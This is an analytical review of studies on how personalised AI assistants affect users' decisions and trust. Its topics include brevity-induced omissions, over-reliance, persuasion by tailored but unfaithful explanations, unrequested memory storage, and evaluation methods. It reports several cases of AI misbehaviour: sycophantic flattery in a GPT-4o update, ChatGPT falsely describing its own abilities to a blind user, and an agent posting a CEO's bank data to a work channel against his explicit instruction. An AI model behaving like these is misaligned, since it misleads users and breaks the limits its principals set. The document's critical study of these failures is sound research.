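An assistant can follow a preference and give a worse answer as a result. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions on topics such as health, money and safety. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A useful answer has to warn about carbon monoxide, even though the question doesn't mention it. Each scenario has two or three critical items like this, which could change the user's decision or protect them from harm.

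Five models answered every question with the relevant facts about the user in memory, then again with the added line "Prefers short, simple answers". Twenty of the scenarios involved choices that depend on the user's values, such as taking a train or a plane. For these, the study also counted how often the model picked an option without explaining the trade-off.

| Model | Missing a critical item, without the line | Missing a critical item, with the line | Picks an option for the user, with the line |
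|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

The line made every model leave out more. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Without the line, the models almost never made the choice for the user (0% to 3%). Short answers could still be complete, since Gemini included a warning about distance in a 23-word answer to the generator question.

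An omission, such as a missing warning, is hard for a user to notice because everything in the answer may be true. The answer could also pass a preference test, since a judge that checks only whether it is as short as the user wanted would approve it. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the answer includes what the situation requires.

The answer keys are open to dispute because one language model wrote them, another checked them and only one person reviewed them. The scoring was cautious, though, since an item counted as missing only if both model judges found it absent. The judges agreed on 82% of items.

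An assistant's own notes can also cause the problem. In another version, a user mentioned in an unrelated chat that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five then left out critical items 5 to 14 percentage points more often than with neutral memory. Some of that increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When the comparison was the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase.

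Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder condition, in which the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out important information and to say when details were missing. It cut Gemini's silent omissions from 54% of answers to 5%, but the share of answers lacking a critical item fell only from 68% to 58%, so the instruction mostly made Gemini disclose omissions rather than include the missing information.

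The second remedy had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then write an answer in the user's preferred style. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did. It also made the models less likely to choose for the user. The rate fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku 5.5.

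## Experiments and ratings with real people

Studies can ask people to choose between two answers, fill in a questionnaire about trust, or make a decision with an assistant's help. These measures can give conflicting results. Someone who asks which of two lamps uses less electricity may like the assistant's answer, rate the assistant as trustworthy and still buy the lamp that uses more. Testing whether the advice helped requires a decision with a known correct answer, because choices and ratings only show what people think of the assistant.

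### How to measure reliance and trust

Researchers test whether advice changed a decision by asking people for their own answer, showing them the assistant's answer and then letting them change theirs. People almost always keep an answer that the assistant agrees with, so *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only the cases where the person and the assistant initially disagree. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person adopts, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

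Suppose a person and an assistant disagree on 100 questions with two options each, and the assistant is right on 60 of them:

| | Person switches to the assistant's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right (60) | 42 (appropriate) | 18 (under-reliance) |
| Assistant is wrong (40) | 10 (over-reliance) | 30 (appropriate) |

Under-reliance is 18 / 60 = 30%, and over-reliance is 10 / 40 = 25%. The person gets 42 + 30 = 72 answers correct, compared with 60 for always following the assistant and 40 for never following it. The number of switches alone doesn't determine this score, because another person could also switch 52 times but adopt 31 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and finish with only 50 correct.

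These rates are based on the outcome of each case, so every wrong answer a person adopts from an assistant counts as over-reliance, even if the assistant is right 95% of the time and following it is usually sensible.

Trust is a belief, so researchers have to ask people about it. Srinivasan and Thomason ask a single question after every problem: how much, from 0 to 10, the person trusts the assistant to help with the task. Longer questionnaires can roughly separate trust in competence from trust in alignment. The one used in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) has eight adjectives about performance, such as "reliable" and "capable", and eight about morals, such as "ethical" and "sincere".

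The longer scales that Rahman and colleagues used had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.91 and 0.97. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, so these scales are reliable, but this doesn't show that people with high scores act on the assistant's advice.

### Individual rankings in Chatbot Arena

Votes are the easiest human judgments to collect in large numbers. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public dataset of votes cast in 2023 on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. They selected the 115 users out of 13,383 who had voted at least 25 times, ranked the models separately for each user, and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

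The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.10) with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once, and 0.43 (0.39 to 0.48) with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

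Both figures come from the same votes, so the gap between them must come from the methods. Elo starts every model at 1,000 points and updates the ratings after each vote. The winner gains

32 × (1 − its expected chance of winning),

and the loser gives up the same amount. A model that beats an equal opponent in its only appearance therefore moves to 1,016. A model that wins six of eight votes against opponents rated 1,000 ends up between about 1,047 and 1,062, depending on the order of its wins and losses. Elo ranks the second model higher, which seems right because one win is weak evidence.

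Under the Bradley-Terry model, an assistant that wins six of eight comparisons against average opponents scores ln(6 / 2) = 1.1 above them. An assistant that wins its only comparison has no finite best score, because a higher score always makes that win more probable. The software returns a high number that depends on its settings, which can put the assistant at the top of the user's ranking. An assistant that loses its only comparison can similarly drop to the bottom.

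Such cases are probably common in this dataset, which covers 20 models and therefore 190 possible pairs. In 25 votes, each model appears 2.5 times on average. The 115 users asked an average of 59 different questions each, which gives about six appearances per model. One user asked 380, so many of the others must have asked far fewer than 59.

The Elo average of 0.43 is good evidence that individual users partly agree with the crowd, and the Bradley-Terry average of 0.04 probably reflects unstable estimates more than unusual tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues instead read the lower figure as a sign that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, and suspect that Elo smooths users' preferences towards the consensus. But each user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes. Small updates keep models close to 1,000 points, but this doesn't favour the consensus order. If these users'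 votes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo average should also have been near zero.

Noise may also explain much of the distance between 0.43 and 1. Suppose every user had identical tastes, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 100 Elo points. A score based on n votes has an error variance of roughly 4 / n, so a user's ranking would correlate with the true one at about

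√(0.36 / (0.36 + 4 / n)).

This gives 0.59 for six appearances per model and 0.43 for 2.5 appearances. Users who agreed completely could therefore produce correlations not far from the one observed. The spread of 0.6 is an assumption, and a larger spread would leave more room for real differences in taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each user's scores for the models from the topics and style of that user's questions. For Elo scores, the average error was 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.69 when predicting the same scores for everyone. This suggests real differences between users, but the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction model by its error on those same 18. A more direct check, which they did not run, would be to split each user's votes in half, rank the models from each half, and see whether the two rankings resemble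 each other more than they resemble other people's.

### Adapting help to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason measured decisions directly, whereas a vote doesn't show whether the preferred answer led to a better decision. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the assistant's answer with a confidence figure, and then gave a final answer. Afterward they learned which option was correct and rated their trust. One group had degrees and chose between two answers to school science questions, with 30 people per condition. The other group were doctors, who chose among four diagnoses, with 20 per condition.

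Doctors relied on the assistant more when they trusted it more. They adopted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three versions of the task, the correlation between trust and switching was 0.80 to 0.95, but it is based on the average switching rate at each trust level, so trust would be a much weaker guide to any single decision. Some of the doctors' reluctance was reasonable, because they got 74% of cases right on their own and the assistant got 71% right.

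The experiments then varied the assistant's behaviour. When trust fell below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer. This cut under-reliance in those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust rose above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which cut over-reliance in those moments by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

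The largest figure in the study, a 38% reduction in "inappropriate reliance", comes from adding the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Each has its own denominator, so the sum can reach 200%, and the 38% is the best result in low-trust moments. A smaller experiment, in which 60 people worked with a real language model (Llama 3.1 8B), is easier to interpret:

| When trust was | Measure | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
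|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are useful, though the comparison isn't fully randomised. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions at random, but trust kept changing during the session, partly in response to the assistant. If explanations lead mildly doubtful people to trust the assistant more, the people still reporting low trust in the adaptive group will differ from those reporting low trust in the ordinary group.

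In most of these experiments, the explanations also could not have been faithful. The assistant was a simulation that gave right and wrong answers at random, so it had no reasons for them, and GPT-4o had written a justification for every option in advance. People still made better decisions when they saw these justifications, apparently because the text made them look at the problem again. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined such a case in their example of highlighted words, where an explanation improves decisions without revealing anything about the model.

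### When to explain and when to slow down

The timing of explanations also mattered. Participants who saw supporting reasons with every answer, whatever their level of trust, did worse than the adaptive group. Among doctors, constant explanations lowered accuracy below that of people who saw none. Constant warnings were also less effective than occasional ones. When the assistant was overconfident, they left highly trusting participants worse off than no warnings did.

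This result favours well-timed help, but the adaptive group also saw fewer explanations, and people may read more carefully when there is less to read. To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, an experiment would need to give one group the same number of explanations at random moments and another group the same number at the wrong moments, for example by offering extra reassurance when trust was already high.

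Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was above 8, even without any explanation. When trust was below 5, showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds didn't make people more willing to accept good advice. The message was also false, because the assistant did no extra reasoning during the delay. If it had worked, it would have increased reliance by giving an unfaithful account of the assistant's behaviour.

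Users don't normally rate their trust in an assistant after each answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the session record, such as using the assistant's recent accuracy. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of low or high trust. For now, an assistant would have to ask users how much they trust it, and asking often would also interrupt them.

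### An assistant that is always wrong

Participants in those experiments learned the correct answer after every problem, which people seldom do when they ask an assistant for advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, depending on the participant, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

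The first three experiments used psychology students and GPT-4.5. The percentages show how often the assistant won the participant over in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback? | Previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
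| 3: 106 students, a question they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | (not tested) | 21% |
| 3: 97 students, a question they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | (not tested) | 48% |

A bad record made the assistant much less persuasive with feedback. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but this evidently did little without feedback.

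The 61% switch rate in the first experiment is less alarming than it looks because participants averaged only 21% confidence in their original answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment is a harder test. Participants started with correct answers, so every switch was a case of over-reliance, and they were 95% confident, so chance would account for only about 3% of switches.

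By that measure, the assistant that had always been right caused the most harm. With feedback, it talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer, against 21% for the assistant with the bad record. Yet those participants had good reason to trust it after four correct answers in a row. An evaluator who looked only at over-reliance in the last conversation would conclude that a good track record is bad for users. A test of whether people rely on an assistant appropriately has to include cases where the assistant is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

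In the second experiment, participants rated, from 1 to 7, how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave the always-right version 3.0 and the always-wrong version 4.0, so they noticed some difference, even though the two were equally persuasive. With feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant 5.6 for errors, but they still couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely, although the assistant had instructions to mislead them. A low trust score from these participants wouldn't show whether they doubted the assistant's competence or its aims.

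Confidence also increased without a gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. People who predicted GPT-4's answers in Hong and Roth's study likewise gained more confidence than accuracy, but the gap was far larger in this experiment.

Prior knowledge gave people some protection against being persuaded of false answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues compared how persuasive the assistant was when it argued for true and false answers. The difference was only about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their own answer. For those who were 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the true answer. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where this protection is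 weakest.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers from an online research platform, all of whom got feedback. In the first conversation where adviser and decision-maker disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of decision-makers and human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of decision-makers after four correct answers and 55% after a mixed record, whereas human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. Part of the reason may be that human advisers often argued badly even for correct answers, making false statements in 35% of those conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

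Few assistants are instructed to argue for false answers, so these rates don't estimate how often people are misled in ordinary use. The comparison between feedback and no feedback applies more generally, and the third experiment randomly assigned who received feedback. The comparison suggests that people correct how much they rely on advice when they see the outcome of following it, and that conversation alone gives them little basis for doing so.

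### Advice tailored to the person

An assistant's knowledge of the user should help most with the many decisions that have no correct answer. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers chose companies for which any order was defensible and assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

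The four groups of 60 participants differed in whether the assistant matched its writing style to the participant's personality and whether it linked its arguments to facts such as the participant's job, age, income and values. Rahman and colleagues call the second kind of personalization "context-based", though it draws on both the user's situation and their preferences. The evidence about the companies was the same in every group.

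| | Without | With | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking, matched style | 40.8% | 53.3% | 1.72 (1.01 to 2.93) |
| Changed their ranking, personal arguments | 35.0% | 59.2% | 2.76 (1.62 to 4.68) |

The effect of style was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Personal arguments had a clear effect, specifically moving people towards the assistant's ranking. Rahman and colleagues measure the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move to turn one into the other. If a participant starts with B, A, C and the assistant recommends A, B, C, two companies are each one place out, so the distance is 2. A participant who then ends on A, B, C has moved 2 places towards the assistant. The average movement towards the assistant was 0.98 without personal arguments and 1.48 with them.

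Personal arguments barely changed how much people trusted the assistant. On a scale up to 7, performance trust averaged 5.25 without personal arguments and 5.41 with them, and moral trust averaged 4.98 and 5.05. Neither difference was significant. Ratings of the assistant's intelligence, likeability and answer quality didn't detectably change either. Only the rating of how much people felt the assistant had influenced their decision rose, from 4.46 to 5.20, but they didn't trust it any less.

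People who began furthest from the assistant's ranking moved the most, partly because they had the most room to move. They were also the least likely to think its ranking was right, so a questionnaire about the quality of the advice would have given the opposite impression of its influence from their behaviour.

Personal arguments had a narrower effect on decisions than the rankings suggest. Participants also used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings moved towards the assistant's recommendation by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 points without them. Personal arguments may have decided close choices between companies without making participants much more willing to invest.

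The assistant presented its ranking as its own judgment and gave reasons tied to the participant's life, but the ranking had been fixed before the assistant knew anything about the participant. An unfaithful explanation was therefore enough to change people's choices when it was plausible and tailored to them. A test that measured preference alignment by how often users accept a recommendation would have counted this as successful adaptation.

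### Explanations from sensors and from memory

An assistant in the home can explain a reminder by citing what its sensors detect now or what the user said in the past. In *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) asked 140 older Americans, with an average age of 66, to compare the two kinds of explanation. Participants watched 16 illustrated scenes with sound, in which an assistant called Robin helps an older man called Arthur. Half showed routine reminders and half showed emergencies.

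In one scene, Robin reminds Arthur to take out the rubbish and explains the reminder using either live data (the bin sensor shows the bin is full) or memory (Arthur has said he prefers to do it on Thursday mornings). Participants rated Robin on seven scales after each set of four scenes, and explanations from live data scored higher on five of them, mainly in emergencies. *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), a shorter paper with 70 participants, reports higher ratings for reliance, satisfaction, likeability and intelligence. The two papers report identical reliability statistics for their scales, so they probably share participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

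The preference makes sense for a smoke alarm, where the user needs to know what is happening now. For routine reminders, the study design may underrate explanations based on memory. Participants had never talked to Robin, so an explanation that mentioned past conversations referred to someone else's history. A person who had told an assistant about their Thursday routine might find such an explanation more convincing. Participants also watched scenes about Arthur without living with the sensors themselves, and they might rate live data differently if it came from their own kitchen.

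Tone affected some of the same ratings. In the shorter paper, the median trust score was 3.75 out of 5 for a warm Robin and 3.35 for a blunt one, while ratings of intelligence didn't differ significantly. The researchers kept the information in the explanations consistent, so the extra trust came from wording. In the larger paper, which compared four personalities, likeability and empathy differed significantly but trust did not. These scales measured only what people said about relying on Robin, and no one had to act on an alert. A study would need to include some false alerts to show whether a better-liked explanation helps people notice them.

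### Judging an answer about a picture nobody can check

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on false answers. Without seeing the image, participants read a model's answer to a question about it, along with the model's explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. In one example, the model's answer is that a photo shows noon, and the reasons given are a clock and the position of the shadows. The explanation sounds careful, but the photo was taken in the afternoon.

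He and colleagues compute two scores to go with such explanations:

visual fidelity = details confirmed in the image / details checked

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers.

Another model checks the details against the image. In the example, it confirms half of them, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The text supports "noon" with a strength of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so its contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which signals that the explanation is weak. Like the page checks in NeXUI, visual fidelity doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

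Showing people the combined score made them 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging the model's answers and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction rating because the study measured whether participants' judgments were correct.

The scores were much less informative on the images that matter most for blind users. He and colleagues compared the average combined score for right answers with the average for wrong ones. The gap was 0.30 on a standard set of visual questions, but only 0.06 on VizWiz, which contains questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photos. For GPT-4o's answers to the VizWiz questions, wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones, so a blind user who relied on the score could trust the wrong answers more.

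### Who took part

The people in these studies are easier to recruit than many of the people who would depend on an assistant. The participants in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were students, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited fluent English speakers in Britain and the United States. All of Rahman and colleagues' participants had invested in the stock market, and 77% used AI at least daily. The older adults knew computers well enough to complete paid studies online, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants. The 115 Arena users were among the most active of more than 13,000, and their questions were in English.

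Novices are probably the most important of the missing groups. In the investment study, participants with less experience felt more influenced by the assistant, and 52% of them changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the more experienced participants. The difference in ranking changes wasn't significant after correction, but it suggests that a sample of experienced investors may understate the effect on people who have never bought a share.

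Another gap is testing with people who have memory problems, because an explanation that cites a past conversation relies on the listener remembering it. Blind people also use different evidence from a sighted person who can't see a particular picture. They may have years of practice at checking descriptions by touch, by sound or by asking someone nearby, and may have more to lose from a wrong answer.

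Each decision experiment also lasted only a single session, with an unfamiliar assistant. Over several months, users would discover some of the assistant's mistakes, such as when a recommended lamp turned out too dim or a booking fell through. They would never discover others, and the experiments without feedback suggest that they would keep trusting the assistant in the areas where those mistakes occur.

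## Records from assistants in use and in training

Assistants in daily use leave records such as saved memories, request logs and user ratings. These can cover months of ordinary life, and they reflect people's real needs. But they rarely come with a control group, meaning a comparable set of people or training runs without the feature under study. The records can therefore show that something happened, and often how frequently, but finding the cause usually takes a comparison.

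### What ChatGPT stored about its users

European law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories that 80 volunteers obtained this way and donated. Each volunteer had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. When ChatGPT saves a memory, the history records a call to an internal tool, and the researchers traced each call to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 saved memories, from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced any memories, about one message in eleven led to a saved memory.

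Users initiated only 84 of the entries, or 4.1%. Dash and colleagues counted these by searching the preceding messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are in English, although 60% of the volunteers lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. A larger audit suggests that any missed requests make little difference to the result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found that ChatGPT had stored over 95% of entries without a request.

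OpenAI's policy allows this, and an assistant that remembered only what users asked it to would be tedious to use. But users who never asked for an entry may not know it exists, so they are less likely to correct it.

About 52% of the entries described the user's mental states, and 73% of those (about 38% of all entries) recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. ChatGPT's memory therefore collects material for adapting to a particular person. Some 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained specially protected data, most often about health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information proactively. GPT-4o assigned these labels, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time about personal data, so the 28% and 7% are rough figures.

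Dash and colleagues then checked how well the entries matched what users had said. They measured what share of an entry's words appeared in the user's text, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the text supported the entry:

| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found there | Average rating for support |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% | 3.4 |
| The user's side of the conversation so far | 63% | 4.11 |
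| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's wider history, including earlier memories | 84% | 4.25 |

The 84% is an average overlap of words, although the paper's summary presents it as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said. The comparison text also includes ChatGPT's own earlier notes, so an entry could match a mistake in those notes. Overlap is weak evidence in any case. If a user once wrote "my sister hates bright light", nearly every word of the entry "User hates bright light" would appear in the history, but the entry would describe the wrong person.

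With the wider history available, GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased something in the text and that 14% followed from it logically. The remaining 9%, about 185 entries, had weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been choosing music for somebody else. The 9% may be too high, because some entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see.

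An entry in an assistant's memory can match a user's words and still mislead the assistant later. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. For example, a user who slept badly for a week might still be listed as an insomniac years later.

Neither audit can show whether an entry changed a later answer, let alone improved it. Testing this would require giving ChatGPT the same request with and without the entry, as laboratory tests of preference use can do. The audits also provide little evidence about omissions. Nobody listed the facts that ChatGPT should have stored, so Dash and colleagues in effect estimated the precision of the memory but not its recall.

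The next audit may be harder. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "dreaming", a background process that builds up ChatGPT's memory from many conversations, so an entry may not have a single triggering message for researchers to trace.

### Smart glasses in daily life

Stored memories reveal little about whether an assistant's help suits the user's situation, but a log of requests can reveal more, particularly if it covers what the user was looking at. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a Google model that receives the camera's images and surrounding sound, and to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send email, browse the web and operate devices. Four of the researchers used the glasses on 5 to 19 days each in February and March 2026 and made 555 spoken requests.

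The four people used the assistant most for looking things up (30%) and shopping (19%), followed by saving notes and documents, handling messages, recalling past events and controlling devices. Only 39% of the interactions involved the camera. Benchmarks for smart glasses mostly test questions about what the wearer sees, so they would miss much of what these people wanted. When one of them asked about the person they were meeting next, the assistant had to check a calendar and search the web. It combined two or more such sources in 29% of interactions.

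Answering a question sometimes required information about the wearer's surroundings. One wearer looked at a crowd near a pier in San Francisco and asked, "What is this line for?" The assistant inferred the location and identified the line as the queue for the ferry.

The published log figures show that only 2% of interactions got no response, but they don't show how often the responses were right. In a separate laboratory study by Liu and colleagues, 12 people used VisionClaw to save the details of a printed receipt. VisionClaw succeeded 58% of the time, and most failures came from misreading small print. The four wearers also saved grocery receipts by looking at them, and some of those notes may well contain similar errors.

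Unlike the log, the laboratory study compared VisionClaw with glasses that could answer questions but not act, and with a phone agent that couldn't see. Participants did each kind of task with all three. VisionClaw was 13% to 37% faster. It completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 90% for the phone agent and 98% when people used the question-answering glasses and finished the job by hand. With 12 participants, these differences in success weren't statistically significant, but they give no reason to think VisionClaw was more accurate as well as faster.

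In daily use, the wearers delegated minor tasks freely but checked purchases and important emails on a screen. Without a screen, they often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed. People's choices about what to check are better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, because checking takes effort. However, these four wearers had built the system and knew its weak points, so someone who bought it might check much less.

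The wearers' requests also changed, starting with weather, news and product searches and later drawing more on their calendars, emails and stored notes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the growing store of personal data, which made the assistant more useful. But the wearers were also adding new functions over the same weeks and presumably learning what worked. Erasing the assistant's memory for half the wearers partway through would help to separate these explanations.

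Every interaction also began with a spoken request. The log has no record of times when a user needed help but didn't ask for it, so it can't be used to measure how well the assistant would have judged when to speak up.

### Live video for blind users

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT's main difficulty was judging when to speak. Eight blind or partially sighted people used its live video feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024, to identify objects and find their way around unfamiliar places. The researchers set the tasks and accompanied the participants for safety, so the study isn't a record of daily life, but the buildings, obstacles and product labels were real.

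ChatGPT did well when the scene stayed still and the answer was in view. It correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa, and it helped another tilt a label to reduce the glare. When the scene changed, it did not speak unless someone asked. One participant turned a spice bottle and asked to hear when the main label came into view. ChatGPT agreed, then stayed silent while the bottle was turned all the way around. Every participant tried to get continuous descriptions, but none succeeded. A participant looking for an umbrella asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before finding it.

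ChatGPT also misdescribed its own abilities. One participant suspected that it wouldn't describe anything new unless asked again. ChatGPT replied that it could describe things as the camera moved, with "No need to ask specific questions." The participant moved the camera and heard nothing. Anyone who used that reply to predict ChatGPT's behaviour would have been wrong, and a blind person who relied on it while walking might have hit an obstacle.

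ChatGPT kept asking some participants to confirm things by sight even after being told about their visual impairment. It also told one participant that there was a staircase behind her, but the video shows none.

A single recorded failure shows that a failure can happen, even without a control group, but benefits are harder to establish. One participant with some remaining vision found a building's entrance after ChatGPT told her to head for a bright area, but she was also listening for people coming in. Without a similar search done unaided or with a sighted helper on a call, it's unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. The study also can't give failure rates for current assistants, because only eight people tried the feature, when it was a few months old.

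### A correct report in the wrong channel

An assistant can get all its facts right and still misjudge the situation. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts a case that Business Insider reported in October 2026. Shane Mac, who runs a software company, set up a personal agent to write a monthly report on his bank accounts. The agent could read the accounts but not move money, and Mac told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and largest expenses to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, in a channel called "Exec-team". A colleague assumed Mac had meant to post the company's balance.

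The Grok Bot agent had access to the company's Slack because Mac had connected Slack to another of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. The agents ran on one shared cloud computer, according to *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026).

The agent's mistake was in who it sent the report to, not in what it recalled. It would have passed a test that asked for Mac's balance, or one that checked whether the report contained the right items. Zaman and Hoque analyze such cases using Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is violated when personal information moves outside the setting it was meant for. A test of this would have to include several possible recipients and score the agent's choice between them. The agent had read-only access to the accounts, which protected Mac's money but didn't restrict where the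 agent could send what it read.

The agent broke Mac's explicit instruction to report only to him, although Heaton writes that it "did what it was told" and picked the wrong destination. The similar names are a likely cause, but one incident can't confirm this. To test it, someone could rename the work channel, leave the connections unchanged and run the report repeatedly with invented balances. If the agent then always chose the private chat, the name mattered. The incident doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, because news stories don't cover reports that arrive in the right place.

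### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Developers train such models with several reward signals, which score possible replies. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Using the ratings still seems sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

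A small example shows how this can happen when no single signal is badly wrong. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 for likely thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is

(1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs-up score,

where w is the weight of the users' ratings. With w = 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w = 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The primary signal still favours frankness by the same margin, but it no longer decides the outcome.

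OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release, which scored the model's answers without showing them to users, didn't detect the sycophancy. In an A/B test, where some users got the new version and others kept the old one, users responded well to the new version. However, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the testers had been told to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

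The A/B test apparently measured whether people liked the new version in the short term. Training had rewarded a similar kind of approval, so the good result was hardly independent evidence that the update was an improvement. An A/B test already has a control group, so a better test would have needed to measure a different outcome, such as whether users made better decisions or still endorsed the advice a month later.

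OpenAI noted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". That is true, but more personalisation wouldn't necessarily have prevented the sycophancy. If each user's assistant had learned from that user's thumbs-up ratings, people who enjoyed flattery would have received more of it.

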